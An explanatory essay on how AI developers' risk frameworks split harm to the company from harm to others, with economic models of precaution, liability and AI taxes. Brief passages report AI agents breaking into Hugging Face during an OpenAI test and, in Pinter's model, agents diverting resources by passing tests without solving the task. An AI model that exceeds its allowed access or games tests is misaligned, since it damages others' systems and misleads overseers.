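# Dividing AI risk into organisational and societal categories, and what the division hides

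## Two definitions of AI risk: loss to the company and harm to others

Companies, standards bodies and governments use the phrase "AI risk" for two different things: the chance that the company behind an AI system loses money, customers or reputation because of it, and the chance that the system hurts someone else. Official schemes for managing AI risk mostly put the two in separate lists or procedures, which may affect how hard companies work to prevent harm to others.

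A single event can harm both a company and other people. *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, a post by Alan Turing Institute researcher Leone de Castris, gives the example of a company whose AI system processes personal data illegally. The company faces a fine, legal bills and bad press, while the people whose data it processed lose their privacy. In a real case cited in *Risks and harms*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the country's privacy commissioner, Angelene Falk, ruled that Clearview AI had violated Australians' privacy by gathering their biometric data online and giving users of its face-matching software access to it. The company's loss and the public's loss may differ in size, and the public's loss occurs even if no regulator ever finds out.

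Organisational risk is the chance of loss to the company through system failure, legal costs, fines or damage to its reputation. Societal risk is the chance of harm to people or institutions outside the company, whether or not the company also suffers a loss. The discussion below is mainly about developers, the companies that train AI models, rather than firms that build on those models or use them.

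### Uncertainty about objectives, or harm to people

The inward meaning of risk comes from general risk management. ISO 31000, a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for organisations of every kind, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" (ISO, 2018). According to the notes to that definition, which appear on the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* glossary page, an effect is any deviation from the expected, and it can be positive, negative or both. The possibility that a product will sell better than planned is therefore a risk, as is the possibility that it will sell worse. Under this definition, something is a risk only if it could affect an objective that the organisation holds.

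ISO and its sister body, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), carried this approach over to AI in a management standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023). The standard shortens the definition to "effect of uncertainty" and drops the objectives, but the surrounding clauses keep the idea by having each organisation set its own AI objectives. Those may concern health, safety or the environment as well as finance. The organisation must also work out which outside parties its AI affects and what they require of it, and then decide which of those requirements it will address. Harm to strangers can therefore count as a risk, but it does so because the company, or a law that binds the company, has included it.

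The definition of risk as harm to others comes from product safety. ISO and IEC's Guide 51, written for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The EU's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, uses the same formula (European Commission, *Article 3*). Neither definition mentions anyone's objectives. The Act doesn't define harm, so the European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), a set of slides for the people drafting standards, uses the ordinary meaning in product law, "injury or damage". For AI, that includes damage to health, safety and fundamental rights.

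The two definitions would lead a manager to record different things. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a more persuasive chatbot. Under the ISO 31000 definition, the risk assessment includes extra revenue as a positive effect and a possible lawsuit as a negative one, and one can offset the other. Under the Guide 51 definition, it includes only the likelihood and severity of harm to users and others. Revenue may matter later, when someone decides how much harm is tolerable, but it cannot reduce the measured risk.

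A company that insures itself against lawsuits reduces its organisational risk, but the people it might injure are as exposed to harm as before. This is why *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review led from Oxford, takes the steps of its risk management process from ISO 31000 but most of the content from Guide 51. It excludes transferring or accepting a risk from its list of remedies because neither reduces harm.

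The same review describes two ways of deciding how much risk is acceptable, which follow the same division. One is "risk bearing capacity", the amount of risk an organisation can take on without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. The other is a limit on harm. American aviation rules limit the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. A rich airline and a poor one face the same aviation limit, though their risk bearing capacities could differ enormously. Frontier AI developers, those building the most capable general models, mostly use a third method, the capability threshold, which is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues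 regard it as a proxy for harm that works poorly for risks that do not show up in a model's performance, such as risks to fundamental rights.

European officials think the two definitions differ enough to matter in law. A company that follows a European "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 does not give companies this presumption because its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies to write a new standard. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, explains in its brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, and that there are "fundamental differences" between this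 and protecting individuals. Companies still have some time to adjust. Legislators amended the Act in 2026, and it applies only in part until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an "AI system impact assessment", a documented process for finding and dealing with effects on individuals, groups and societies, and ISO/IEC (2025) have since published a separate standard for it, ISO/IEC 42005. But the planning chapter of 42001 puts risk assessment and impact assessment under separate headings, so harm to others has its own procedure, which is not called "risk" assessment. How much this separation matters depends on whether the people who run the risk assessment, and who set budgets from it, act on the impact assessment's findings.

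### One list or two

The best-known American scheme, *AI RMF 1.0*, lists harm to organisations alongside harm to people and ecosystems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, wrote this risk management framework as voluntary guidance for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. Its examples of harm to people include harm to a person's rights or safety, discrimination against a group, and damage to society at large. Harms to an organisation include damage to its operations or reputation and losses from security breaches. Harms to an ecosystem include damage to the global financial system, supply chains and the natural environment.

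Leone de Castris nonetheless classes the NIST framework with the organisational approaches. That looks odd next to the three headings, but makes more sense given NIST's description of risk tolerance as an actor's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". NIST prescribes no level, and says each organisation should define a reasonable tolerance where no law or industry guideline sets one. Yet it also observes that the risk left over after treatment falls directly on users and affected communities. So a company decides how much risk to accept, though other people bear a good part of it. NIST does set one outer limit, which is that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them. NIST also concedes that using the framework will not by itself "provide the appropriate incentives".

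NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). According to a notice on the web edition, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. All three topics concern harm to others, so an organisation that uses the framework as its checklist could lose some of its prompts to consider such harm, while keeping the prompts about its own operations and reputation.

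Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources explicitly separates the two kinds of risk in guidance it wrote for a voluntary safety standard, which it has since developed into the *Guidance for AI Adoption* of October 2025. The department first asks organisations to assess harm to people, to groups and communities, and to "societal structures" such as democratic participation and access to education. It then covers commercial, reputational and regulatory risks to the organisation itself. It gives priority to people over the organisation.

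Yet the Australian lists overlap. The organisation's list includes lost trust "due to harmful or unlawful treatment of consumers, employees or citizens" under reputational risk, and breaches of law under regulatory risk. Somebody has usually been harmed before either happens. Much of the organisation's list therefore consists of harms to other people that have led to losses for the company. Harms that cause the company no loss appear only on the list about other people.

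### Where a risk arises and who bears the loss

An "organisational" risk could be one that begins in the organisation, with its staff, code or decisions, or one that hurts the organisation. Dividing risks into an organisational list and a societal list confuses where a risk begins with whom it hurts. Classifying risks by both origin and who is hurt gives four categories.

| | The loss falls on the developer | The loss falls on others |
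|---|---|---|
| **The risk arises inside the developer** | A hardware fault wipes out a training run, and the developer pays for the computing time twice. | **The cell that two lists tend to miss.** The developer tunes a chatbot to keep people talking. The product works as intended and makes money, and some users become dependent on it. |
| **The risk arises outside the developer** | Thieves copy the trained model, and a rival sells a cheap imitation. | A fraudster uses the model to write scam messages, and the victims lose their savings. |

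The lost training run is organisational in both senses, and the scam is societal in both. The theft of the model began outside the company, but security managers would still put it on the company's list because the company loses by it. In practice, then, a risk counts as organisational if it harms the organisation, wherever the risk began.

The same rule puts the chatbot on the societal list, with scams, election interference and whatever else strangers might do with AI. People inside the company chose it and could reverse it, but on that list it looks like something outside the company's control. Nothing has failed, so nobody files an incident report, and the finance department sees only a successful product. Leone de Castris uses a similar case, a technically sound and profitable system that causes psychological harm such as addiction, to argue that companies should examine both the organisational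 and the societal side of a risk. Part of the argument is that companies that look outward will notice legal and reputational threats to themselves sooner. The advice is sensible, but it covers only harms that eventually become such threats.

Accidents can belong in this cell too. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of OpenAI's own tests.

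The structure of a two-list scheme makes such risks easy to misplace, but whether companies do misplace them is a question for evidence. The line between risks that arise inside and outside a company is also less clear than it looks in a table. The fraudster wrote the scam messages, but the developer decided what the model would refuse to write. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the same company may both build a model and sell services on top of it, and that customers who retrain a model become something like producers themselves. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation's role helps determine which requirements apply to it and to what extent, so a company has a stake in how it describes that role. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that, where schemes sort AI systems by sector or level of risk, firms may game the categories to lighten their duties. Developers have a similar incentive to describe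 a risk as arising outside the company, because they can then avoid having to fix it.

Some kinds of harm to others need names of their own, because each can drop out of a company's reckoning in its own way:

- **Catastrophic harm** is harm on the scale of mass deaths, very large economic loss or worse. Laws that use the idea set different thresholds.
- **Latent harm** becomes visible only years after the act that caused it, perhaps after the manager who approved the act has left. NIST uses the word a little differently, for a risk that lies dormant at one stage of a system's life and may grow as the system changes.
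- **Diffuse harm** is spread over so many people, or caused by so many companies, that no single claim is worth bringing or possible to prove.

Diffuse harm is the hardest kind to picture. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of 86 academic works, covers dangers ranging from eroded democracy to environmental damage and generally finds that such risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually. One of its examples is fake online content, which can lower trust across a society without directly harming any one person. In that case, there is no individual victim to seek compensation from the company. The review concludes that the providers of AI models should bear responsibility for potential costs to society, but this leaves open how to work out each provider's share.

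### Why anyone divides the lists

There are good reasons to keep the two kinds of risk apart, and the plainest is that a company has more control over risks to itself. A manager can change the company's training data, security and release dates, but cannot do much about the labour market or public debate. NIST notes that organisations developing an AI system often have no information about how others may use it. The hospital or bank that deploys the system knows far more about the patients or borrowers involved. If a company's risk register (its internal list of risks, with the likelihood, size and person responsible for each) included every way AI might alter society, it would be long, and the company could act on few of the entries.

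Another reason for the division is that the two kinds of risk take different expertise to assess. An accountant can estimate what a week of downtime costs, but estimating how a hiring tool affects older applicants takes different skills and, often, conversations with them. NIST's framework reflects this by describing two audiences. The people who design, build and run AI systems manage the risk, while a separate group, which includes researchers, advocacy organisations and affected communities, supplies context and helps to set the boundaries. A team given both jobs could easily do only the one it already knows how to do.

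Someone also has to be responsible for each risk, and "harm to democracy" does not fit naturally into anyone's job at a software company. Dividing the lists lets a company put a named person in charge of each risk on its own list and lets governments take charge of the rest. This arrangement is weakest for the cell marked in the table, because a government cannot easily see a decision made inside a developer, and the developer's own list does not cover it.

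One way around the division is to restate harm to others as loss to the company, as NIST does for privacy. Its *Getting Started* page for the Privacy Framework describes problems that affect individuals first and may then hurt the organisation through non-compliance costs, lost customers or a damaged reputation. NIST argues that connecting the two puts privacy on a par with the other risks executives manage, and so helps it compete for funding. This probably works well when the company ends up bearing the cost of the harm. If it bears only a small part, the company records only that part in its books, and an executive reading them would think the harm itself was small.

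The strongest argument for a separate societal list is that it can record a harm at its full size, including the part that will never cost the company anything. A single list measured in company losses would omit that part, so it could be worse than keeping two lists. The argument against the division is that the societal list can fill up with harms that no one has a budget to prevent. The division can also carry over into what companies tell investors through materiality, the test of whether a matter is important enough to report.

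Companies do not pay for all the harm they cause, and this would still be true if each kept a single list of risks. The resulting gap in incentives is therefore not evidence against the division. It is unclear whether the division only describes the gap or also widens it. If it widens the gap, two developers facing identical fines, lawsuits and public anger would spend different amounts on preventing the same harm, because one of them had classified it as a risk to society rather than to the company. Otherwise, redrawing the lists would change some headings but not behaviour.

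## How much of the harm to others reaches the company as a cost

A developer's financial reason to prevent harm to others depends on how much of that harm comes back to it as a cost.

### Pigou's taxes and Coase's reply

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in a decision and that the price does not reflect. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the British economist Arthur Pigou gave the examples of a landowner who preserves game, so that rabbits overrun the farm next door, and a factory whose smoke damages buildings and adds to people's laundry bills. It is hard to make the owner pay for such harm, so the business is more profitable for the owner than for the country as a whole, and the owner does too much of it.

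When a new machine undercuts an old one, the owner of the old machine loses money, but buyers gain as much from the lower price, so Pigou saw no case for delaying the new machine. By that reasoning, a translation agency that loses its customers to a chatbot has suffered a loss but not an externality. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of possible AI taxes, similarly argue that replacing workers is not in itself an externality, but that its wider effects may be, for instance when governments lose payroll taxes just as more people need support. The harm that a developer ought to pay for is therefore smaller than the sum of everyone's losses.

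Pigou proposed that the state tax activities that harm outsiders and subsidise those that benefit them. Most countries already taxed alcohol heavily. Britain's National Insurance Act went further and allowed employers, local authorities or water companies to be charged for an unusually high sickness rate if their neglect had caused it. The ideal tax equals the harm that one more unit of the activity does to outsiders. Economists say that such a tax makes the company internalise the harm, because it bears a cost it would otherwise leave to other people.

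In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Ronald Coase (1960) argued that harm is reciprocal: "To avoid the harm to B would inflict harm on A." In one example, a rancher's cattle trample a neighbour's crops, and the third steer in the herd destroys $3 of crops a year. If the law makes the rancher liable, keeping that steer costs $3 in damages. If it doesn't, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have the steer gone, and the rancher would give up that money by keeping it. Either way, the steer costs the rancher $3, so the herd ends up the same size and the law affects only who pays whom.

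Later economists turned this into the "Coase theorem", but Medema (2020) argues in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* that the theorem was never Coase's point. Coase's negotiated solutions were "little more than a convenient fiction", meant to expose the error in Pigou's approach. Coase stressed that bargaining costs money, because somebody has to find out whom to deal with, contact them, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When smoke affects a vast number of people, those costs may be so high that government regulation does better, though Coase added that regulation is expensive too and that doing nothing is sometimes cheapest.

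Most AI harms fall on people who could not complete the steps Coase describes for making a deal. Someone who will receive a scam message next year does not know it, so they don't know there is anything to negotiate. People not yet born cannot negotiate at all. When many victims do know about a risk, each would benefit from a deal whether or not they contributed to it, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Coase's point that harm is reciprocal still holds, because making a developer safer also has costs, which may include useful products arriving late or never.

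### What a company would spend on precaution

Suppose a developer can spend an amount *x* on precaution before it releases a model, say on testing and security. The probability of a serious accident is *p*(*x*), which falls as spending rises. An accident costs the company *L* directly, in broken systems and lost work, and costs outsiders *H*. Some of the outside harm comes back to the company through lawsuits, fines or lost custom. The fraction that does so is the cost share, *s*, which lies between 0 and 1. A company that cares only about money will choose *x* to make this as small as possible:

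*x* + *p*(*x*) × (*L* + *sH*)

Society as a whole, which includes the company, would want to minimise the same thing with all of the harm counted:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × (*L* + *H*)

Suppose *p*(*x*) = 0.2e^(−*x*/50), with all money in millions of dollars. The chance of an accident is then 20% without any precaution, and each further $50 million spent on precaution cuts it by nearly two-thirds. Suppose also that the company's own loss is 200, the outside harm is 10,000 ($10 billion) and the cost share is 0.02. The figures are invented to make the arithmetic clear.

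The company stands to lose 200 + 0.02 × 10,000, or 400, in an accident. It should keep spending until the last dollar of precaution saves one dollar of expected loss, which happens when (0.2/50) × e^(−*x*/50) × 400 = 1. This gives *x* = 50 × ln 1.6, or about 23.5, and a 12.5% chance of an accident. Society stands to lose 10,200, so the same calculation gives *x* = 50 × ln 40.8, or about 185, and a chance of about 0.5%.

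This can happen even if the company is neither reckless nor badly informed. At 23.5, another million dollars of precaution would save the company slightly less than a million, but save everyone together about $25 million.

The company's risk register would contain an expected loss of 50, which is 12.5% of 400. The full expected loss is 12.5% of 10,200, or 1,275. Other values of *s* give the following results:

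| Cost share | Company's spending ($m) | Chance of accident | Expected loss on the company's register ($m) | Expected loss to everyone ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 40 | 2,040 |
| 0.02 | 23.5 | 12.5% | 50 | 1,275 |
| 0.1 | 78 | 4.2% | 50 | 425 |
| 0.5 | 152 | 1.0% | 50 | 98 |
| 1 | 185 | 0.5% | 50 | 50 |

The register entry is almost the same in every row. A company that expects to pay for more of the harm also takes more precaution, and with this curve the two effects cancel exactly whenever the company spends anything on precaution. With other curves they would not cancel exactly, but the entry would still be a poor guide to the harm outsiders face. An auditor who saw "expected loss: $50 million" could not tell whether outsiders faced $1.2 billion of expected harm or almost none.

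In the table, the first increases in the cost share above zero also appear to matter most. Raising the share from 2% to 10% leads the company to spend another $55 million and removes $850 million of expected loss. Raising it from 50% to 100% leads the company to spend another $34 million and removes less than $50 million of expected loss. A policy that makes companies pay for a tenth of the harm they cause might therefore be well worth having, even though it falls far short of full compensation.

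If organisational and societal risks were listed separately, the organisational list would include this accident's direct loss of $200 million and, if its compiler is thorough, another $200 million for lawsuits and lost business. The societal list would include the $10 billion. Neither list would include *s*, which links the two, so a manager could read both without learning how much of the harm the company has a financial reason to prevent.

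Now suppose the compiler leaves out the second $200 million because harm to outsiders belongs on the other list. The company then plans as if *s* were zero. With only $200 million apparently at stake, the first dollar of precaution seems to save just 80 cents, so the company spends nothing and the risk stays at 20%. This shortfall would be an effect of classification, separate from the effect of a low cost share. Correcting the list would raise spending from zero to $23.5 million, but raising it further to $185 million would take a higher cost share.

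Mistakenly leaving the risk at 20% instead of 12.5% adds $750 million to the expected harm to outsiders. The company itself is only $6.5 million worse off, because its expected loss is $80 million when its total bill could have been $73.5 million. Hardly anyone inside would notice a difference that small, which explains how such an error could last, though we can't tell from the model whether real companies make it.

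Suppose the $10 billion of harm would fall evenly on 100 million people, and they tried to strike Coase's bargain with the company. Raising precaution from 23.5 to 185 would leave the company about $114 million worse off, so each person would have to pay it about $1.14. In return, each person's expected harm would fall by about $12. Nobody could arrange this bargain, though, because contacting 100 million people and collecting a dollar from each would use up much of the gain, even if they all agreed to pay.

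### How harm comes back to a company

The 2% in the example is an assumption. In practice, *s* is the sum of several consequences that a company faces, or fears it will face, for hurting someone.

Liability is the most direct way for harm to others to become a cost to the company. A court can in principle make the company pay for a victim's whole loss. But if only one in fifty equally harmed victims wins full damages, the company pays for only 2% of the harm. Victims may not know that an AI system was involved, may be unable to prove whose it was, or may find out after the time limit for suing has passed. The company may also be unable to pay. When harm is spread thinly across many people, often nobody has a claim worth bringing.

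Regulators can fine a company, which raises *s*, or order it to take a precaution, which sets *x* directly and makes *s* matter less. Either way, they have to know what is happening inside the company. Faivre and Cen point out that the necessary auditing and evaluation methods are immature, and that governments struggle to compete with private employers for people who understand AI. The US budget for 2026 gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models, up to $10 million. A fine may also have little relation to the harm, because the law usually caps it or ties it to the company's size.

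Customers mostly punish a company for harm to themselves. A hospital will drop a supplier whose AI tool leaks its records, but it has less reason to care if the same developer's chatbot misleads strangers. Sometimes the customer does the harm, as when a fraudster pays for a subscription, and sometimes the customer enjoys the product that causes it, as with a chatbot that fosters dependence. In those cases sales can rise with the harm, and the share of it that reaches the company as a cost could even be negative.

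Damage to reputation reflects more of the harm, because people who are not customers can be angry too, though this depends on their connecting the harm with a particular company. When they blame AI in general, careful developers suffer along with careless ones. A product that frightens people may also impress them, and Faivre and Cen add that developers often benefit from claiming that their models are more powerful than others, which can feed public fear.

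Unlike the rest, staff can act before anyone is hurt. An engineer who thinks a release is dangerous can object, refuse, resign or go public, and losing good engineers is costly. Staff also see decisions that regulators and customers can't, including the profitable design choices that tend to fall between the two lists. But they can act only on dangers they know about, and in a large company each team may know only a part. Staff who own shares lose money if they raise the alarm successfully. And a developer that can easily replace the people who leave loses little when they go.

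### Investors who price the loss, and companies that hold back

Pressure from investors may not be enough to make up for this, even though they would lose money in a disaster and ought to mark down companies that make one more likely. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a theoretical paper by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, explains why. In Pinter's model, companies give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to things their owners did not want, such as passing a performance test without solving the underlying problem. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a shared loss that destroys part of everyone's income becomes more likely. Pinter mentions the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 as a reminder that one company's agents can damage another's systems.

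When investors in the model value a company's future income, they allow for their exposure to the common loss. But they treat the probability of that loss as fixed, because each company is a tiny part of the economy and its investment barely changes the odds. In a single-sector economy, under conditions that Pinter sets out, companies then install too much AI capacity. In one numerical example they install 1 unit when 0.86 would be best for people's welfare. A small cut by all companies would make people better off, although no company would gain by cutting alone.

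In the precaution model, each company's cost share is its own small part of the economy's loss. Its managers could record its full exposure and still have no reason to act, because that exposure would be nearly the same whatever they did. A single list of risks would therefore be no better here than separate organisational and societal lists. The size of the problem is uncertain. Pinter asked four leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied that agents divert relatively little and that the common risk hardly makes things worse for now.

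Companies hold AI back when it endangers them, but this is only weak evidence that the cost of harm to others reaches them. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) shows why. It models a company that uses AI rather than trains it, and that chooses how widely to deploy the system and how much to spend on security. A more capable system is more productive, but it often needs wider access to data and more freedom to act, so a breach does more damage where the company's controls are poor. Outsiders lose *e* dollars for every dollar the company loses, so the company bears 1/(1 + *e*) of the total loss.

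Choi works through four industries, using IBM's figures on the average cost of a data breach to rank how badly companies in each would suffer. Deployment is on an arbitrary scale, and the values are illustrations, not estimates:

| Industry | Outsiders' loss per $1 of the company's loss | Deployment if there were no security risk | Deployment the company chooses | Deployment best for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
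| Retail | $0.30 | 4.00 | 2.62 | 2.26 |
| Industrial | $0.50 | 4.00 | 1.98 | 1.22 |
| Financial services | $1.00 | 4.00 | 1.84 | 0.26 |
| Healthcare | $1.50 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The healthcare company uses a quarter as much AI as it would in a world without security risk, but society would be better off if it used none. The company limits its use because of the size of its own potential loss, so its restraint is little evidence of whether it pays for anyone else's losses. Observers would still call it cautious, and its managers could truthfully say they had given up a great deal for safety.

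The last column assumes a regulator that can limit deployment but cannot control how much the company spends on security. If the regulator could set both, the financial company's limit under Choi's formula would be about 0.53 instead of 0.26. A regulator that cannot make a company careful has to restrict it more, which is a good reason to look for a charge that rewards care.

### Taxes on AI

Faivre and Cen give three purposes for taxing AI: discouraging harmful activity, distributing its costs and gains, and paying for oversight. The externalities they list range from higher electricity and water bills near data centres to catastrophic risk, which they say developers do not factor into their decisions about release and scale. They describe American proposals including Senator Bernie Sanders's one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund, and Senator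 Mark Kelly's fund for workers and infrastructure, to which technology companies would contribute. Virginia's legislature has approved a tax on the electricity that data centres use. None of these measures would charge a developer according to how likely its models are to cause a disaster.

A tax encourages precaution only if the bill falls when the company takes more care. In the worked example, a properly designed tax would equal the harm the company does not already pay for, $9,800 million, multiplied by the chance of an accident. The company would owe $1,225 million if it spent $23.5 million on precaution and about $48 million if it spent $185 million, so it would spend $185 million. It would pay the tax before anything went wrong, and no victim would have to sue.

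A tax on profits does much less. Suppose the government takes 40% of a company's profits and lets it deduct both its precaution spending and any losses. Every term in the company's calculation shrinks by the same proportion, so 23.5 remains the best choice. Faivre and Cen reach the same conclusion about windfall taxes, which apply to unusually high profits. These taxes can raise money from the largest developers, but they don't charge them for particular harms. A tax on computing or electricity may reduce total AI activity, but it applies to safety tests as well as dangerous training runs, so a developer that doubled its testing would pay slightly more.

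A poorly targeted charge on AI capacity can also lower welfare. Pinter extends the model to two sectors and adds a small charge on capacity. In the numerical example, charging one sector raises welfare and charging the other lowers it, because expansion in the second sector makes the first sector's product scarcer and more valuable, which draws the first sector's AI agents back to useful work. Charging both sectors still raises welfare overall. Pinter also considers companies that pay to verify what their agents are doing. More verification alone does not always raise welfare, partly because it pushes up wages and makes useful AI work less profitable, but under the model's conditions, moving a little money from new capacity into verification does.

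The proposal closest to a charge that rewards care is what Faivre and Cen call a benchmark-based exemption. Companies whose systems do well on set tests of safety, fairness or privacy would pay less tax. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may learn to pass the tests while changing little about the underlying risk, much as AI agents do in Pinter's model.

The standard objection to corrective taxes is that the harm is hard to measure, and the objection is serious here. Faivre and Cen describe the probability and expected harm of frontier risks as inherently speculative. In the example, though, a charge based on a poor estimate of the harm would work almost as well as a perfect one. If the government believed that outside harm was $5 billion instead of $10 billion and charged accordingly, the company would spend about $152 million on precaution. Precaution and expected losses together would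 cost society about $250 million, compared with $235 million under a perfect charge and $1.3 billion with no charge. The government does need some way to tell a careful developer from a careless one, because otherwise the charge would not vary with *x* and would have no effect on it.

Some harms may be unsuitable for taxation even if they are measurable. Faivre and Cen put privacy violations and discrimination in this group, since a price implies that a company may discriminate as much as it can afford to. They also note that companies may treat any tax as a fee and carry on. In the precaution model, that is acceptable if the fee is right and money can make up for the harm, but not if the harm is irreversible.

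### Benefits that also go to others

The main argument against charging companies for all the harm they do is that they don't collect all the benefit they create either. Among the services that benefit people who don't pay for them, Pigou ranked scientific research and invention as the most important, because rivals copy inventions and the rewards soon pass to the public as lower prices. The economist William Nordhaus later estimated how much innovators keep, using data on American business outside farming since the Second World War. According to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of his work, they kept only about 2.2% of the total gain. They captured about 7% at first, and that share then shrank.

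Later work also finds large spillovers. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers conclude that the social benefits of innovation are many times its cost, even under conservative assumptions. A 2020 summary by the think tank ITIF gives a range of $4 to $20 in social benefits for each dollar invested. If AI resembles other inventions, a developer that had to pay for all the harm but kept only a fiftieth of the benefit would release far less AI than would be best for society.

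The worked example partly supports this. Suppose a model would bring the world $5 billion in benefits, and the developer would keep 2.2% of that, or $110 million. If the developer pays for 2% of the harm, its precautions and expected losses come to $73.5 million, so it goes ahead. If it had to pay for all the harm, its costs would be $235 million, and it would cancel a model that would have left the world more than $4.7 billion better off.

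The charge stops only models of middling value. If developers keep 2.2% of the value a model creates, one worth less than about $3.3 billion to the world would not cover its developer's costs even without the charge, and one worth more than about $10.7 billion would go ahead despite it, but more safely. If developers keep 7%, the affected range is roughly $1 billion to $3.4 billion. Nordhaus's 2.2% is an average over decades of very different inventions, so a developer's share of the gains from AI could be higher or lower.

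A stronger version of the objection is that the two distortions cancel out. They nearly do when a company decides whether to release a model, because a company that keeps about 2% of the benefits and pays about 2% of the harm faces roughly the same choice as society on a smaller scale. They don't cancel out for precaution, because the company pays the whole cost and saves only 2% of the outside harm it prevents. The developer of the $5 billion model is right to release it, but should have reduced the 12.5% chance of disaster.

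Excusing companies from paying for harm is therefore a poor way to reward them for the benefits of their products. In the example, a developer that spends $23.5 million on precaution leaves others to bear $1,225 million of expected harm, which is in effect a subsidy. A developer that spends $185 million on precaution leaves others to bear about $48 million, so the more dangerous company gets a subsidy about 25 times as large for the same product. Pigou proposed taxes on harm and bounties for benefits, and these work better as separate measures. If the government charged for the harm in full and also paid a fixed $126 million to whoever released the model, the developer would release it and still spend $185 million on precaution. However, officials would have to judge which models deserve the payment, and they may be no better at estimating benefits than harm.

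All of this assumes that spending more always reduces the risk. If no amount of precaution could bring the risk of an accident below 5%, and an accident would do $1 trillion of harm to others, the expected harm would be at least $50 billion. Release would make sense only if the benefits to everyone, not just the developer, exceeded that. A developer that bore 2% of the harm to others would owe $20 billion after an accident, which few companies could pay.

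## Catastrophes larger than the company could pay for

A court can order a company to pay for all the harm it caused, but it cannot collect more than the company has. *The Judgment Proof Problem*, a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyses the consequences. A company is judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages a court would award. Harm beyond the value of its assets costs it nothing, so it has no financial reason to take more care to prevent an enormous disaster than one just large enough to bankrupt it.

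### Bankruptcy as the worst case

In the precaution model of the previous section, an accident cost the company $200 million directly and cost outsiders $10 billion. Suppose that courts hold the company liable for all of that harm, and that it has $2 billion available to pay claims. It stands to lose $2.2 billion, so it spends about $109 million on precaution. The best amount for society would be about $185 million. If the harm to outsiders were $100 billion, the best amount would rise to about $300 million, but the company would still spend $109 million, and its victims would recover 2% of their losses.

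A richer company would take more care with the same model. The harm to others in this table is $100 billion throughout:

| Assets available for claims | Company's spending ($m) | Chance of accident | Expected harm to others ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20% | 20,000 |
| $0.5 billion | 51 | 7.1% | 7,100 |
| $2 billion | 109 | 2.3% | 2,300 |
| $20 billion | 220 | 0.25% | 250 |
| $100 billion | 300 | 0.05% | 50 |

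The first row could describe a start-up that has already spent its investors' money. A company close to failure has the least to lose and may also be the most tempted to release something risky.

The $2 billion company's risk register would show an expected loss of $50 million whether the harm to others were $10 billion or $100 billion, because the register counts only losses to the company, and bankruptcy is the largest loss it can record. A separate list of societal risks would show the difference. But the classification doesn't cause the judgment-proof problem. Merging the lists would leave the company's assets, and therefore its incentives, unchanged.

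The legal rule makes some difference. Strict liability makes a company pay for every accident it causes, while negligence makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell showed that negligence works better when companies are short of money, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. In the model, a company with $2 billion would still choose to be negligent when the harm is $10 billion, because precaution and expected losses would cost it about $159 million, against $186 million if it took full care. But a company with about $3.6 billion would take full care, although it could pay for little more than a third of the harm. For harm of $100 billion, a company would need about $37 billion to make that choice. This assumes that a judge can work out afterwards what adequate precaution would have been, which is harder for a new kind of AI model than for a lorry's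 brakes.

### Limited liability

Companies can also partly choose how much they stand to lose. Limited liability means shareholders risk only the money they invested, and it protects a parent company the same way when a subsidiary causes harm. A developer could put its riskiest work in a thinly funded subsidiary and keep its valuable assets elsewhere.

*The Limits of Limited Liability*, a 2021 study by Pat Akey and Ian Appel, tested whether this kind of protection changes behaviour, using pollution from American plants. US law can make the owner or operator of a polluted site pay to clean it up. Federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company also had to pay for its subsidiary's site, until the Supreme Court settled the question in *United States v. Bestfoods* in 1998. The Court ruled that owning and controlling a subsidiary did not by itself make the parent liable. The parent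 usually had to have run the polluting facility itself. The ruling strengthened parents' protection in some regions and changed little in others, where judges already took a similar view.

Akey and Appel compared subsidiaries' plants in the two groups of regions before and after the ruling. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% where parent companies gained protection, relative to plants in the other regions. The evidence suggested that the plants had invested less in reducing pollution, not that they had produced more.

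The ruling changed who paid one type of cost, so the total effect of limited liability could well be larger than 9%. But plants pollute every year, and their managers have a fair idea of what a clean-up costs. Managers may respond less to the legal consequences of a disaster that no company in their industry has ever had.

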